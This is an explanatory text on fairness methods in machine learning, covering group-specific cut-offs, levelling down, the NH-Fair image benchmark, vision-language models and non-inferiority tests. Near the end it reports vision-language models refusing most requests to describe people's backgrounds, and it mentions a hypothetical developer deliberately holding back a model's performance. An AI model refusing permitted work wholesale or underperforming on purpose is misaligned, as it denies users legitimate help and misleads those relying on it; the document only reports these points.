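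The validation set must not contain cases from the model's training data. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, tested a widely used open-source tool that sets group cut-offs, fitting it on the training data as the tool's documented examples do. This worked badly for random forests, which had almost memorised their training cases. In a health survey of 15,830 people, the cut-offs were meant to close a selection-rate gap of 8.9 percentage points but widened it to 25.3 on new cases. When Narla held back a quarter of the training data to set the cut-offs, they reduced the gap from 8.6 points to 3.7.

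Keeping the number of people selected constant matters too. In Narla's test on consumer loans, one model predicted default 2.8 times as often for the poorest quarter of borrowers as for the richest. The tool brought this ratio close to 1 by raising the share of borrowers predicted to default from under 4% to about 40% in every income group, although only 20% of borrowers actually defaulted. The tool maximised balanced accuracy, which gives defaulters and repayers equal weight however rare defaults are. This change of objective also contributes to the accuracy losses Narla reports, which reach 15.9 percentage points.

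Very small groups can make the results meaningless. Narla's COMPAS test data included seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant, and the gap was measured between the groups with the highest and lowest selection rates. Across all the datasets, the tool narrowed the gap in 9 of the 14 cases where the gap had exceeded 20 points. Leaving out groups with fewer than 30 test cases raises this to 13. Where the gap was already below 5 points, the tool widened it in three cases out of four, so an organisation with a small gap may be better off leaving its cut-offs alone.

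Cut-offs can also go out of date when a group's base rate changes. Suppose a group has a base rate of 40%, a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20%, so its selection rate is 44%. If its base rate rises to 50% and the error rates stay the same, its selection rate rises to 50%, and cut-offs that had produced demographic parity no longer do so. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) proposes a correction that needs no new outcomes. It estimates each group's new base rate from unlabelled cases, adjusts the predicted probabilities to match, and chooses the cut-offs again.

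### When some decisions have to be random

Hardt and colleagues showed that equal opportunity needs only one fixed cut-off per group if scores vary smoothly. Equalized odds is harder to satisfy because two error rates have to match at once, and it can require randomizing some decisions.

Suppose a lender's scores are more informative for group A than for group B. In group B, the lender uses a cut-off with a true positive rate of 70% and a false positive rate of 20%. In group A, any cut-off with a false positive rate of 20% has a true positive rate of 90%, so no single cut-off matches group B. But the lender can combine two:

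| Cut-off in group A | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 60% | 5% |
| Lenient | 100% | 65% |
| Random mixture | 70% | 20% |

In the mixture, the lender approves everyone above the strict cut-off, nobody below the lenient one, and a random quarter of those in between. This makes predictions for group A as poor as those for group B, without benefiting group B.

Hardt and colleagues calculated what such rules would cost a lender, using 301,536 American credit scores from 2003 for people in four racial groups. They assumed the lender breaks even on people with an 82% chance of not defaulting.

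| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| Most profitable cut-off for each group | 100% |
| One cut-off for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

The percentages are illustrative. The researchers counted a default on any of a person's accounts, which is much more common than a default on a single new loan, to make the difference between the two error-rate rules easier to see.

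### Four programmes with limited places

The study by Rodolfa and colleagues is the best-known evidence that separate cut-offs can improve fairness with almost no loss of utility. Three of its four settings came from work with governments. The fourth was a hypothetical programme to help teachers raise money for classroom projects, based on public data from the American charity DonorsChoose.

| Setting | Predicted outcome | Base rate | Places | Groups compared |
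|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health outreach, Kansas | Jail booking within a year | 12% | 500 | White and non-white people |
| Housing inspections, San José | Violation within a year | 43% | 500 | Richer and poorer neighbourhoods |
| Dropout prevention, El Salvador | Not returning to school next year | 25% | 10,000 | Students too old for their grade and others |
| School crowdfunding, United States | Project not funded within four months | 24% | 1,000 | Poorer and less poor schools |

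The models were useful before any adjustment. Their precision was about twice the base rate in three settings and more than four times the base rate in Kansas.

The researchers first adjusted a large set of models in the Kansas data. All the unadjusted models had significant disparities, so choosing the fairest of them would not have been enough. Using separate cut-offs changed precision by an average of −0.06 percentage points (standard deviation 0.87 points).

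They then tested the method over time, as a programme would use it. They trained models on past data, used a later cohort to choose a model and set the cut-offs, retrained it with that cohort included, and measured the results on an even later one. They repeated this for five cohorts in El Salvador and nine or ten in each of the other settings. In Kansas, the true positive rate for white people had been 1.4 to 2 times the rate for Black people, and the adjustment brought the ratio close to 1. The ratio between white and Hispanic people also improved but varied more, probably because Hispanic people made up only about 11% of each cohort.

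Precision changes by at most one percentage point in any setting, which is no more than 5 people in a programme with 500 places, or 100 students in one with 10,000.

More complicated methods did no better. Choosing the best model for each group gave similar precision but was worse at equalising true positive rates for Hispanic people, apparently because a model can look best on a small group by chance. The researchers also tried a model trained with Zafar and colleagues' method to have similar false negative rates across groups. When they selected its 500 highest scorers, the disparity was no smaller than with an unconstrained model. Limiting a gap at one cut-off during training doesn't limit it at the cut-off needed to fill 500 places.

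### How far the Kansas and San José results extend

Carnegie Mellon University, where the researchers worked, announced the study in broad terms. *Machine Learning Can Be Fair and Accurate* (Aupperlee, 2021) quotes Rayid Ghani, one of the researchers, as saying "You actually can get both." The study is more careful, presenting the four programmes as counterexamples to the belief in a large trade-off and calling for more work on when a trade-off does arise.

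All four programmes offer help or inspections to a small share of those who might need them. The researchers suggest that this keeps the loss low because people in need are common on both sides of the cut-off near the top of the ranking, so a small shift is enough to equalise the rates. A programme that selects half the population might have to move its cut-offs much further. In Kansas, precision stayed about the same at every programme size they tried, which is some evidence against this concern, but only from one population.

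The study measured only one kind of fairness, equal true positive rates. Achieving it can reduce utility more than it did in that study. In the credit-score example, it lowered the lender's profit by 7%.

The researchers reported that the differences in precision were not statistically significant, with p-values from 0.47 to 0.84, so differences of this size would often arise by chance if the adjustment had no effect. A real loss could still go unnoticed in five to ten cohorts that vary from year to year, and showing that a loss is negligible takes a different kind of test. The small size of the measured changes is better evidence than the p-values that little precision was lost. It supports the conclusion that, in these four programmes, separate cut-offs greatly reduced a large disparity with a loss of precision that most managers would probably accept.

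### Cut-offs compared with fairness training

If changing the cut-offs works this well, fairness constraints in training may be unnecessary. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, compared the two approaches on five prediction tasks from American census surveys and one from a health survey. They trained 11,000 models, using four standard model types alone and combined with five fairness methods. They measured unfairness as the largest difference between any two groups in true or false positive rates.

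"Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness" argues that two mistakes distorted earlier comparisons of fairness methods. Researchers often required exact equality between groups from post-processing but allowed other methods a small gap, which gave those methods an advantage in accuracy. They also compared methods built on different underlying models, so a better model could look like a better fairness method.

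Cruz and Hardt correct the second mistake by reversing the fairness adjustment, a step they call unprocessing. Suppose an ordinary model is 82% accurate with a gap of 20 points, and a fairness-trained model is 79% accurate with a gap of 5. Neither is better on both measures, so the engineer chooses new cut-offs for the fairness-trained model that maximise accuracy and ignore fairness. If its accuracy rises only to 80%, its scores are less informative than the ordinary model's. The ordinary model with fair cut-offs would then probably be more than 79% accurate at a gap of 5 points.

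In every comparison, the researchers took the model with the highest accuracy after unprocessing and varied its cut-offs. The resulting models matched or beat all the others at every level of fairness, within the margin of error. Computing the cut-offs took seconds, while some of the fairness methods took ten to a hundred times as long as ordinary training.

Allowing a small gap can also make random decisions unnecessary. Cruz and Hardt give an example in which exact equalized odds requires them, but a tolerance of 5 percentage points does not. Their software finds the best cut-offs for any tolerance.

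Fairness training did help on three of the five census tasks, where the most accurate model after unprocessing came from a fairness method. It produced better scores, perhaps because it used more computing time, and the engineer could still choose the cut-offs afterwards.

Theory supports the result because cut-offs are optimal when scores are close to the true probabilities. Theorists have constructed cases where post-processing does worse, but none appeared among the 11,000 models. All the data came from tables, where standard methods already predict about as well as possible, so the result may not hold for images and text. Separate cut-offs also require group labels for every decision, while some other fairness methods need them only during training. The method that lost the least utility in the comparison may still have lost some.

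### Choosing the trade-off after training

An organisation that uses fairness training usually has to retrain its model each time it wants a different balance between fairness and accuracy. If it adjusts cut-offs instead, it can train once, compare the whole range of options and choose later. This is useful if a regulator tightens its rules, or if the people accountable for the decisions want to see how each option affects fairness and accuracy.

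*Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* presents GFB, a method meant to combine this flexibility with the benefits of fairness training. GFB trains the model so that later changes to the cut-offs give a better trade-off between fairness and accuracy. Suppose a lender that ignored fairness would approve people in group A with more than a 50% chance of repaying, but demographic parity raises this cut-off to 60%. Parity then excludes everyone between 50% and 60%. If most of these people are close to 60%, lowering the cut-off slightly lets most of them back in, so a small relaxation of parity recovers most of the lost accuracy. GFB therefore learns features that push predictions in this range towards the parity cut-off while keeping predictions accurate.

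The table compares GFB with ordinary cut-offs and with the better of two methods that need retraining for each trade-off. The score summarises the whole range of trade-offs, and higher is better.

| Dataset | Ordinary cut-offs | GFB | Best retrained method |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (photographs) | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| UTKFace (photographs) | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Adult (census records) | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
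| COMPAS (criminal records) | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.84 |

GFB scored higher than ordinary cut-offs on all four datasets, but on Adult and COMPAS the difference was smaller than the variation between training runs. The clearest gain was on CelebA, an image dataset. This is consistent with Cruz and Hardt's results, which suggest that ordinary scores leave little room for improvement on tabular data and more on images. GFB so far handles only two groups and yes-or-no outcomes, and it doesn't cover equalized odds.

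### What cut-offs can't fix

Changing a cut-off doesn't change how the model ranks people within a group. If a model ranks people in group B almost at random, a lower cut-off selects more people from the group, but still almost at random. Hardt and colleagues therefore recommend post-processing only when better features and more data are no longer an option.

Organisations that buy their models may have no option but to change decision thresholds after training. In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) studied this situation using 168,550 student records from a public college in Ontario. They built a model to predict which students would complete their programmes, then tried six post-processing methods under the restrictions a vendor's contract might impose. The methods moved errors between groups without consistently reducing the disparities. Two of them favoured groups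 that were already better off, because the implementations used group size to decide who was disadvantaged. The study simulated the restrictions at only one college, but it shows why an organisation should check who receives the errors as well as whether the gap has narrowed.

An organisation can't apply separate cut-offs if it doesn't know which group each person belongs to, and the law may forbid it from using that information. *CAFP* (2026) offers a post-processing method for such cases. It queries the model twice for each person, once with each group label, and averages the predictions. This removes the direct influence of group membership on the score, but not disparities that come from other features, such as a postcode that correlates with race.

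### When equal precision hurts the disadvantaged group

Some fairness rules lead to cut-offs that harm the group they seem meant to protect. One such rule requires equal precision (also known as positive predictive value), which in lending means that the same share of approved applicants must repay in each group. The developer of COMPAS used a similar standard to defend its tool against charges of racial bias.

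In *Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Baumann, Hannák and Heitz (2022) worked out the most profitable cut-offs under this rule. In one simulation, a bank gains 7 from a repaid loan and loses 3 from a default, so without a fairness rule it approves everyone with at least a 30% chance of repaying. The two groups are equally large, with base rates of about 40% and 60%.

| | Disadvantaged group | Advantaged group |
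|---|---|---|
| Cut-off without the rule | 30% | 30% |
| Precision without the rule | 51% | 63% |
| Cut-off with the rule | 44% | 8% |
| Precision with the rule | 60% | 60% |

More of the disadvantaged group's borrowers score just above the original cut-off, which lowers the group's precision. The bank raises that precision by refusing those borrowers, and lowers the other group's precision by lending to members who will almost certainly default.

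When the advantaged group is only a tenth as large as the other, the bank does best by approving everyone in the advantaged group *except* those with more than an 84% chance of repaying. Rejecting the best applicants in the small group costs the bank less than rejecting many profitable applicants in the large one.

Baumann and colleagues found a similar problem in COMPAS data when they treated releasing someone who reoffends as much worse than detaining someone who doesn't. Without a fairness rule, the best policy was to detain everyone with a risk above 15%. Requiring equal precision raised the cut-off to 27% for white defendants and lowered it to 5% for non-white defendants, almost all of whom would be detained.

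## Checking whether any group has been made worse off

An organisation that has retrained a model or moved its cut-offs will usually check overall accuracy and the gap between groups. Both can look good even when the change has made one group worse off, so the organisation also needs to compare each group's results before and after.

### What overall accuracy and the gap leave out

Suppose a hospital uses a model to screen 1,000 patients, 900 from group A and 100 from group B, and is considering four models to replace it. The figures are invented.

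| | Accuracy in A | Accuracy in B | Overall accuracy | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 90% | 80% | 89% | 10 points |
| Model 1 | 91% | 71% | 89% | 20 points |
| Model 2 | 89% | 89% | 89% | 0 |
| Model 3 | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| Model 4 | 93% | 82% | 91.9% | 11 points |

Model 1 keeps overall accuracy at 89% because it makes nine fewer mistakes in group A and nine more in group B. Model 2 closes the gap by making nine more mistakes in group A and nine fewer in group B. Model 3 also closes the gap, but by making 90 more mistakes in group A and no fewer in group B. Reaching equality this way, by making a better-served group worse off without benefiting the others, is called levelling down.

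Only Model 4 meets the per-group no-harm condition, and its gap is slightly larger than the current model's. A team that looked only at the gap would choose Model 3 over Model 4, even though Model 4 is more accurate for both groups.

Accuracy counts a missed cancer and a false alarm as equal mistakes, so the hospital should also compare each group's rate of the most harmful errors.

### How fairness methods level down

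*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) describes an imaginary system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white patients. Suppose 100 white patients and 100 Black patients will develop cancer, and the system flags 80 of these white patients and 60 of these Black patients.

The hospital can lower the cut-off for Black patients and catch, say, ten more cancers in exchange for more false alarms. Lowering it further would cause too many false alarms, so the hospital stops there. If it insists on equal true positive rates, it has to raise the cut-off for white patients until the system misses ten more of their cancers, which does nothing for Black patients.

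Many fairness methods take both steps at once. Requiring equal rates doesn't specify how high the rates should be, so the method looks for the most accurate solution, which is usually to change the least certain decisions in both groups. For example, the earlier lender, with two groups of equal size and a density of 1 around the threshold, could close a 20-point gap in selection rates by moving both thresholds by 0.10, which lowered accuracy by 1 point. If it leaves group A's threshold alone, it has to move group B's by 0.20. Accuracy in group B then falls by $0.20^2$, or 4 points, and overall accuracy falls by 2 points, twice the loss from moving both thresholds.

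Mittelstadt and colleagues found the same pattern when they ran the tutorial code of Fairlearn, a popular open-source toolkit, on the Adult census data. They enforced equal selection, true positive and true negative rates in turn, and each time the disadvantaged group's rate rose and the other group's fell. A method from a second toolkit, AI Fairness 360, had the same effect. Standard fairness reports don't show this because they give only the difference between the two groups' rates. The researchers acknowledge that a falling rate isn't always levelling down, because the fall may have been needed to help the other group.

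Their alternative is to require a minimum selection rate for every group. On the Adult data, they raised this minimum step by step. The rate for women rose while the rate for men stayed the same, until the two matched, and then both rose together. Reaching parity this way loses more accuracy than ordinary demographic parity. They also tried a lower minimum, equal to the rate women would have had under ordinary parity. This was more accurate than parity and did not lower the rate for men, but the rate for women remained below it.

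A minimum rate helps a group only if more positive decisions are good for its members. A lender could meet any minimum true positive rate by approving everyone, including people who will default, so someone still has to decide how many mistakes are acceptable.

### Whether levelling down is ever justified

The most direct objection to levelling down is that it hurts people for nobody's benefit. In medicine, a less accurate model means more missed diagnoses. Mittelstadt and colleagues add that it can insult the people whom equality is supposed to help. When Jackson, Mississippi, was ordered to desegregate its public swimming pools, the city closed them all, and in 1971 the US Supreme Court let the closure stand. Black and white residents then had equal access to public pools, but Black residents could see that the city would rather have no pools than share them. Levelling down may also reduce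 the pressure for better remedies, such as collecting better data or making health care easier to get.

Strict egalitarians reply that inequality is bad in itself, even when it has no bad effects. On this view, a city that abolished public housing would make things better in one way, because nobody would have a home that others were denied. But most egalitarians also care how well off people are, so they can say that levelling down makes a situation better in one way but worse overall.

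The case for taking something away is stronger when people share a fixed supply. American colleges have given prominent men's sports far more money than women's, and most couldn't afford to fund every team at the men's level. Those colleges can equalize funding only by taking money from men's sports. Women gain what men lose, so this isn't levelling down in the strict sense.

Finding one patient's cancer doesn't stop a hospital from finding another's unless follow-up scans are limited. If the hospital can scan only 500 people, flagging fewer white patients frees scans for Black patients. The same change to a model can therefore benefit no one at one hospital but shift scans from white patients to Black patients at another, depending on how many scans each hospital can do, which the training data don't record.

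Levelling down can also serve as a temporary protest. Benton County, Oregon, suspended all marriage licences until the state resolved whether same-sex couples could marry. Mittelstadt and colleagues suggest that a developer could similarly hold back a model's performance for a company's main customers, to give the company a reason to make the model work for everyone. They accept that such a purpose could justify levelling down but find that machine learning researchers rarely state one. This seems right for most of the methods in use, which lower a group's results only because that is the easiest way to satisfy an equation.

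### When a constraint harms the group it is meant to help

A fairness requirement can make the disadvantaged group worse off, as Ben-Porat, Sandomirskiy and Tennenholtz showed in *Protecting the Protected Group* (2019). In their example, a bank gains 1 from a repaid loan and loses 2 from a default, so it lends to anyone with more than a two-thirds chance of repaying. The table scales the example to 420 people in each group.

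| | People | Chance of repaying | Loans without the rule | Loans with equal opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 280 | 75% | 280 | 280 |
| | 140 | 25% | 0 | 0 |
| Group B | 140 | 100% | 140 | 120 |
| | 280 | 0% | 0 | 0 |

Without the rule, 67% of group A and 33% of group B get a loan. But the bank approves all the good borrowers in group B and only 210 of the 245 in group A, or 86%, so under equal opportunity, group A counts as disadvantaged. To approve all of group A's good borrowers, the bank would have to lend to the 140 people with a 25% chance of repaying, which would lose 175. It can instead equalize the approval rates for good borrowers by refusing 20 of them in group B, which loses only 20. This lowers the share of group B that gets a loan to 29% and gives group A no additional loans.

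The harm comes from a wrong assumption about what people value. Equal opportunity counts only loans to people who will repay, but in this example everyone benefits equally from a loan. Ben-Porat and colleagues proved that a profit-maximising bank won't make the disadvantaged group worse off if the regulator's assumptions and people's real preferences agree on which group is disadvantaged. In that case, everyone in that group who would have got a loan without the rule still gets one.

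The regulator doesn't need to know people's preferences exactly. If its estimate of each person's benefit is within a factor of 1.5 of the truth, it can be sure which group is disadvantaged once one group's estimated benefit is more than $1.5^2=2.25$ times the other's.

The theorem guarantees only that the group won't be made worse off. In the example, demographic parity matches what applicants want, but group B gains nothing. Each loan to someone in group B who is certain to default would lose the bank 2, whereas refusing someone in group A with a 75% chance of repaying gives up an expected profit of only 0.25. The bank would therefore level down, reaching parity by refusing 140 people in group A.

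Fairness constraints can also harm a group over time. Ben-Porat and colleagues cite earlier work showing that both demographic parity and equal opportunity can lead a bank to lend to people in the disadvantaged group who will probably default. Those defaults then lower the group's average credit score.

### Why image classifiers can get worse for everyone

Fairness methods can do more damage in computer vision than in the lending examples. Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022), in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, found that many of these methods made image classifiers less accurate for every group, including the worst-served one. In one test, they trained classifiers on the CelebA photographs with a penalty for unequal true positive rates. A stronger penalty made the rates more equal but lowered accuracy for the worst-served group.

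Their explanation divides error into noise, bias and variance. A large neural network can fit its training images almost perfectly, so its error on them is close to zero in every group. The true positive rates on those images are then already equal, so a penalty calculated from them has nothing to correct. The gap appears only on new images, where it comes mostly from variance.

The methods can still narrow the gap on new images by making the network worse. If a network classifies 95% of group A and 90% of group B correctly, replacing 40% of its predictions with coin flips lowers its accuracy to $0.6\times95\%+0.4\times50\%=77\%$ in group A and 74% in group B, so the gap shrinks from 5 points to 3. Zietlow and colleagues suggest that some fairness penalties may work similarly, by adding noise to training, and that unsuitable artificial images could have a similar effect.

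They recommend reporting the accuracy of the worst-served group, which random predictions can't improve. The true positive rate of the worst-served group is less useful because a classifier that always predicts "yes" scores 100% on it. They also tried to reduce variance directly by generating more varied training images for whichever group had the lowest accuracy on held-out data. This was the only method in their tests that improved performance for the disadvantaged groups.

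### The NH-Fair benchmark

Tan and colleagues built their 2026 benchmark, NH-Fair, to find out how often fairness methods avoid harm. It covers seven image datasets and 13 methods, including general training techniques that weren't designed for fairness. They ran 100 to 200 searches for good settings for each combination of method and dataset, and did the same for the unconstrained baseline. Each result is an average of five runs, and the whole benchmark took more than 10,000 hours on high-end graphics processors.

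They sort each result into one of four zones by comparing the two groups' accuracy (AUC for medical images) with the baseline. Of the four hospital models above, Model 4 would be in the optimal zone, Model 2 in the sub-optimal zone and Model 1 in the unwanted zone. The last column counts the results on test data for every method except random augmentation, which did much better than the rest.

| Zone | Better-served group | Worse-served group | Results |
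|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | Gains | Gains | 22 |
| Sub-optimal | Loses | Gains | 9 |
| Degradation | Loses | Loses | 39 |
| Unwanted | Gains | Loses | 13 |

Nearly half of these 83 results were worse for both groups, and only about a quarter were better for both. The counts exaggerate the harm because many of the losses are smaller than the variation between runs. The zones have no tolerance for this variation, so a method exactly as good as the baseline would land in one zone or another by chance. But the counts still support the benchmark's main finding that most fairness methods don't reliably beat a well-tuned unconstrained model.

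Results on the validation data, which Tan and colleagues used to choose a version of each method, could be misleading. A method called DFR, which retrains only the last layer of the network on data balanced between groups, was in the optimal zone for all seven datasets when measured on the validation data, but for only two when measured on the test data.

Even the tuned baseline could be improved. The main search used two optimisers. When the researchers tried a third, AdamW, on the skin-image dataset Fitzpatrick17k, the unconstrained model's AUC for the worst-served group rose from 88.4% to 90.5%, matching the best of the 13 methods.

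One of the seven datasets, Waterbirds, contains pictures of birds rather than people. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the groups are defined by whether the background is water or land. Many methods improved both accuracy and fairness on this dataset. DFR, for example, raised accuracy for the worst-served group from 84% to 89%. Tan and colleagues found such gains harder to achieve on datasets of people, and warn that relying on Waterbirds could make fairness methods look better than they are.

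### Random augmentation: no harm, but little change in the gap

Random augmentation was the only method in the optimal zone on all seven datasets. It alters training images at random, for instance by rotating or shifting them, to make them more varied. It uses no group labels and added only about 2% to computing time. Tan and colleagues left out colour changes, which could have altered people's apparent skin type.

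Each cell of the table gives the figure for the tuned baseline, then for random augmentation. Figures are AUC for the two skin-image datasets, HAM10000 and Fitzpatrick17k, and accuracy for the others, all in percent. Gaps are in percentage points.

| Dataset | Task | Groups | Overall | Worst-served group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Wavy hair | Sex | 86.57 / 86.72 | 83.76 / 83.89 | 6.76 / 6.80 |
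| UTKFace | Sex | White or not | 92.75 / 93.19 | 91.78 / 92.19 | 2.26 / 2.34 |
| FairFace | Ethnicity | Sex | 66.76 / 68.37 | 66.34 / 67.69 | 0.87 / 1.44 |
| Facet | Visible face | Sex | 67.55 / 67.83 | 64.25 / 64.94 | 4.31 / 3.78 |
| HAM10000 | Malignant lesion | Age | 88.35 / 89.09 | 84.68 / 84.67 | 4.11 / 4.99 |
| Fitzpatrick17k | Malignant condition | Skin type | 89.74 / 91.29 | 88.39 / 90.15 | 2.92 / 2.51 |
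| Waterbirds | Type of bird | Background | 85.63 / 86.09 | 84.20 / 84.52 | 2.87 / 3.14 |

Tan and colleagues write that augmentation consistently improves parity, but the gap in the last column widened on five of the seven datasets. The changes are about as large as the variation between runs, or smaller, so augmentation had no clear effect on this gap. Other measures look slightly better. Results for the worst-served group improved on six datasets and did not change on the seventh, and the selection-rate gap narrowed on five.

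A method can avoid harming any group without narrowing the gap between groups, as can happen with separate classifiers for each group. On FairFace, accuracy rose by 1.4 points for the worst-served group and 1.9 points for the other. Someone who cares most about the worst-served group should welcome this, while someone who wants equal error rates has reason to object. The objection is stronger when the groups compete for something, because a group that gains less may then fall behind. Anyone claiming harmless fairness has to show that no group lost and that the chosen gap narrowed.

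Tan and colleagues also combined augmentation with fairness methods. On UTKFace, they added it to GroupDRO, which gives more weight in training to the group with the highest loss. Compared with the baseline, the worst-served group's accuracy rose from 91.8% to 92.2% and the gap fell from 2.3 points to 1.6. They describe this as fairness without harm, but adding the gap to the worst-served group's accuracy shows that the best-served group's accuracy fell from 94.0% to 93.8%. That drop is too small to distinguish from chance, but someone who saw only overall accuracy and the gap would have missed it. The same combination lowered overall AUC on HAM10000.

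### Skin images

The clearest case of levelling down in the benchmark is on HAM10000, where the groups are patients below and above the age of 60. GapReg and MCDP add a penalty for disparity to the training loss. The last row shows the gap in correct predictions among patients with the same diagnosis, averaged over malignant and benign lesions.

| | Unconstrained model | GapReg | MCDP |
|---|---|---|---|
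| AUC, best-served group | 88.8% | 85.6% | 83.4% |
| AUC, worst-served group | 84.7% | 82.6% | 80.3% |
| Selection-rate gap | 17.8 points | 3.3 points | 0.4 points |
| Equalized-odds gap | 11.8 points | 1.9 points | 0.5 points |

MCDP is almost perfectly fair by the measures in the last two rows, but its scores are worse at separating malignant from benign lesions in both age groups. Its decisions may be even worse, because only a useless classifier can satisfy both demographic parity and equalized odds when base rates differ. If malignant lesions are more common in older patients, as the unconstrained model's selection rates suggest, then MCDP must be close to useless. It could produce these results by calling nearly every lesion benign.

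MCDP also did well on Fitzpatrick17k, where the groups are people with lighter and darker skin. It raised AUC from 88.4% to 90.5% for the worst-served group and from 91.3% to 93.4% for the best-served group, leaving the gap almost unchanged. Another method, Bias Mimicking, resamples the training data to break the link between group and diagnosis. It helped both groups and narrowed the gap on both sets of skin images, but on CelebA it lowered accuracy for both groups and widened the gap. A hospital therefore has to test a method on its own patients rather than rely on results from elsewhere.

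### Vision-language models

Vision-language models answer questions about images in words. Developers train them on far more varied data than they use for single-purpose classifiers, so they might be fairer. Tan and colleagues tested this by having several open models do the benchmark tasks without further training. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

Results varied greatly between tasks. On UTKFace, Google's Gemma 3 27B was 97.3% accurate with a gap of 0.9 points, better on both than the tuned baseline. On CelebA, it was 74.0% accurate, compared with 86.6% for the baseline. LLaVA-1.6 34B was 44.8% accurate on CelebA, worse than a coin flip, with an accuracy gap of 21 points. Yet its equalized-odds gap was under 3 points, compared with 18 for the baseline, because it was about equally inaccurate for men and women with the same type of hair.

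Larger models were usually more accurate but often had larger gaps. The table compares the smallest and largest versions of three models from the benchmark, and two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2, with results averaged over the five datasets the researchers tested them on.

| Model | Parameters | Accuracy | Worst-served group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 | 7 / 34 billion | 68.2% / 70.8% | 66.1% / 66.9% | 3.9 / 7.3 points |
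| Qwen2.5-VL | 7 / 72 billion | 77.4% / 78.4% | 75.7% / 76.3% | 2.9 / 3.4 points |
| Gemma 3 | 4 / 27 billion | 67.3% / 75.8% | 61.6% / 74.4% | 10.5 / 3.2 points |
| Llama 3.2 | 11 / 90 billion | 74.5% / 76.0% | 69.3% / 70.5% | 10.1 / 11.1 points |

On average, the worst-served groups did better with larger models in all four cases, although the gap widened in three. But averages over datasets can hide losses, just as averages over people can. On CelebA, accuracy for the worst-served group fell from 46.8% with the smallest LLaVA model to 32.7% with the largest.

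The wording of the question can matter as much as the choice of model. When the researchers rephrased the question about wavy hair for Gemma 3 12B, overall accuracy rose from 66% to 75%, but only one group benefited. Its accuracy rose from 65% to 89%, while the other group's fell from 67% to 65%. Most of the other rewordings made much less difference, but a developer who picks prompts by overall accuracy could create a large gap between groups without noticing.

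### Whether reducing bias lowers a general model's performance

Removing bias from a general-purpose model is riskier than adjusting a single-purpose one, because the change may affect tasks nobody considered. Tan and colleagues provide some evidence on this by comparing the original CLIP, an older model that matches images with captions, with two debiased versions. FairerCLIP adjusts the model's internal representations of images and text so that they contain less information about group membership. SFID finds the features that carry the bias and replaces their values.

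| | CLIP | FairerCLIP | SFID |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, accuracy | 74.1% | 73.8% | 72.1% |
| CelebA, accuracy gap | 16.0 points | 15.6 points | 13.7 points |
| FairFace, accuracy | 57.4% | 56.8% | 52.7% |
| FairFace, accuracy gap | 0.3 points | 0.9 points | 2.4 points |
| Waterbirds, accuracy | 78.1% | 77.8% | 75.7% |
| Waterbirds, accuracy gap | 7.0 points | 8.6 points | 5.8 points |

FairerCLIP preserved performance but did little to improve fairness. Across all seven datasets, it never changed overall accuracy or AUC by more than 0.6 points, and the gap narrowed on four and widened on three. SFID had larger effects, both good and bad. On CelebA, it cut the equalized-odds gap from 16 points to 4, but accuracy fell for both groups, by 3.4 points for the best-served and 1.1 points for the worst-served. On FairFace, it lowered accuracy by almost 5 points and widened the accuracy gap.

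These losses are evidence that debiasing can damage a general model, but they come from image classification with one fairly old model. They leave open whether debiasing makes today's language models worse at their main uses, which are writing, reasoning and programming.

Safety training can also reduce usefulness by making models refuse requests. Tan and colleagues asked the vision-language models to describe the ethnic and cultural background of people in photographs. The two Llama 3.2 models refused 81% and 95% of the time, and the LLaVA models between 26% and 47%. There may be good reasons to refuse such a request, but a model that refuses everyone shows no gap between groups, and here the refusals left too few answers for the researchers to measure one.

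## Testing whether a reported improvement without loss is real

A fairer model can match the old one's accuracy on a test set and still be less accurate in use, because a test set is only a sample of the people the model will be used on. Anyone who claims an improvement without loss has to show that, beyond the test set, the gap between groups shrank and utility did not fall. The usual significance test is poorly suited to showing that utility did not fall.

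### Why "no significant drop" is weak evidence

Researchers often support a claim of no loss by reporting that accuracy did not fall significantly. The test behind this statement assumes, as its null hypothesis, that the original model and the fairer one are equally accurate. The p-value is the chance of measuring a difference at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true, and researchers usually call a difference significant if its p-value is below 5%. A high p-value can mean that the models are equally accurate, or that the test set was too small to detect a difference.

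The fewer applicants a lender tests its models on, the more likely it is to find no significant drop in accuracy, even when there is a real one. Suppose a lender's fairer model is really one percentage point less accurate than the old one, and the lender compares them on 1,000 past applicants. For 10% of the applicants, one model is right and the other is wrong. The standard error of the measured difference is then about one point, so the measured drop has to be about two points to be significant. The lender has only a 17% chance of seeing such a drop. With 200 applicants, the chance is below 7%.

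### Non-inferiority tests

A non-inferiority test requires evidence that the new model isn't much worse than the old one. Medical researchers use such tests to compare new treatments with established ones. The null hypothesis is that the new model loses at least $m$ in utility, where $m$ is the tolerance the organisation fixed in advance. With this null hypothesis, having too little data makes the claim of no loss harder to support.

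Let $b$ be the share of test cases that only the old model gets right, and $c$ the share that only the new model gets right, so the measured loss is $b-c$. With $n$ test cases, the new model passes if

$$(b-c)+1.645\sqrt{\frac{b+c-(b-c)^2}{n}}<m.$$

The left side is the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval for the loss. If one model is right and the other wrong on 10% of cases, and both have the same measured accuracy, $b$ and $c$ are both 0.05. With a margin of one percentage point, the condition becomes $1.645\sqrt{0.1/n}<0.01$, so the lender needs about 2,700 test cases.

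Even with 2,700 cases, a new model that is exactly as accurate as the old one fails the test about half the time, because chance makes it look worse that often and any measured loss is enough to fail. For an 80% chance of passing (80% power), the lender has to replace 1.645 with 1.645 + 0.842, which raises the requirement to about 6,200 cases.

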